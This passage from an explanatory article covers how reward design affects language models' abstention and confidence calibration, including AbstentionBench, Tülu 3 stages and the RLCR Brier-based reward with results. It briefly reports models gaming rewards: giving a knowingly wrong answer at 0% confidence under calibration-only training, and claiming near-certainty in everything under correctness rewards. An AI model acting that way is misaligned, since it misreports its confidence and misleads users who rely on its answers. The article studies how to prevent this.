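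Another reason for doubt is that the reward favors guessing on questions that are merely too hard, even though it teaches a model to spot faulty ones, as Abstain-R1's did. Suppose a model estimates a 1% chance that a problem is faulty and has a 5% chance of solving it if it isn't. Answering earns about 0.05 on average and refusing earns 0.01, so the model should guess, although it will be wrong about 95% of the time.

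### Reasoning models and missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. A typical question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

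Training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average in a comparison of two reasoning models, s1.1 and a 70-billion-parameter copy of DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained less even on mathematics and science, where they were more accurate.

However, this result isn't direct evidence about rewards, because the copy learned only by imitating R1's answers. If accuracy rewards taught R1 to answer everything, the copy may have learned to do the same from R1. Alternatively, the demonstrations may have contained too few abstentions.

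More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention improved in most categories with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then declined after reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. But on questions with missing context, the sharpest drop came during supervised fine-tuning. By contrast, in Becker and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3 refused slightly more biographies after reinforcement learning than before it. So a final stage of reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce abstention, and its effect probably depends on the tasks and rewards.

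Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one test and got worse on another. It often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution and still not abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning models and ordinary ones. The models seem to have kept some of the information they needed to decide when to abstain, but their training gave them little incentive to use it.

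### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing a reward for abstaining, a developer can have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

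where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions such as a 70% chance of rain.

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that the model does best when q equals p, since any other value lowers its average score by the square of the difference. If it has a 70% chance of being right, it scores 0.49 on average by stating 70%, 0.45 by stating 50% and 0.40 by stating 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if honesty gives the best average score.

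An honest model earns p², so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If it gives 1710 a 40% chance of being the year Rømer died and 1712 a 25% chance, answering 1710 earns 0.16 and answering 1712 earns about 0.06.

The reward needs its first term, c. With the Brier score alone, an honest model would average −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for the answer 1710. It could get a perfect 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that training for calibration alone can lead to this behavior.

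They also show that not every proper scoring rule works in place of the Brier score. If q is the model's stated confidence, the logarithmic score gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its penalties have no limit. Even with 1 point added for being right, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right scores about −0.27 on average, while a deliberate mistake stated with 0% confidence scores 0. The deliberate mistake scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

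RLCR is closely related to the reward in TruthRL. Suppose a user sees an answer only if its stated confidence is above a threshold t. A reward of 2(1 − t) for a right answer, −2t for a wrong one and 0 for a withheld one has its break-even point at exactly t. With t at 50%, these are TruthRL's rewards of +1, −1 and 0. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer with confidence q earns

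∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

and a wrong one earns −q², which are RLCR's rewards. RLCR thus trains the model for every threshold at once, and a developer can choose one afterwards.

### Results for RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a form of GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and they had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs that contained the evidence. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence.

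They compared RLCR with a reward for correctness alone. They also trained a classifier, a second model of the same size, to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The "Ranking" columns give the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The last three columns are averages over six other tests.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Other tests, accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
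|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 54% | 53.3% | 40 | 54% |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 50% | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 66% | 53.9% | 24 | 58% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 69% | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |

With the correctness reward, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100 on both sets of tests, so the model must have claimed nearly 100% confidence in almost everything. For the untrained model, the two add up to about 93. On HotpotQA, the correctness reward reduced calibration error only because accuracy rose, as happened with PPO for Llama on GSM8K. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error grew.

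RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost only about 1 point of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from having the model analyse its uncertainty. Telling the correctness-trained model to do this analysis reduced its error only from 37 to 34, while the RLCR model had an error of 9 even when told to skip it.

The classifier was trained by supervised learning on answers labeled right or wrong, and on HotpotQA it did almost as well as RLCR. After training on mathematics, both had a calibration error of 10, and the classifier was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (78% against 67%). So supervised training can also teach calibration if it includes wrong answers labeled as wrong. RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar tests, and RLCR needs only one model.

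In the mathematics experiment, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the model on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 before training it with RLCR. On other kinds of questions, its calibration error was lower than with RLCR alone (18 compared with 25), but so was its accuracy (43.8% compared with 50.9%). They suspect that the supervised stage made the model lose some of its knowledge.

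An error of 21 points on unfamiliar tests is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question, so that its confidence in them added up to more than 100%. All these results come from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

Almeida's company, TypeSafe, is selling a product with a similar aim. AI Engineer reports that TypeSafe's first public model, Jev, launched on 15 September 2026 and returns decisions with probabilities. TypeSafe calls its training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions", but Almeida did not disclose the algorithm or any reliability results in his talk, which he gave before the launch.
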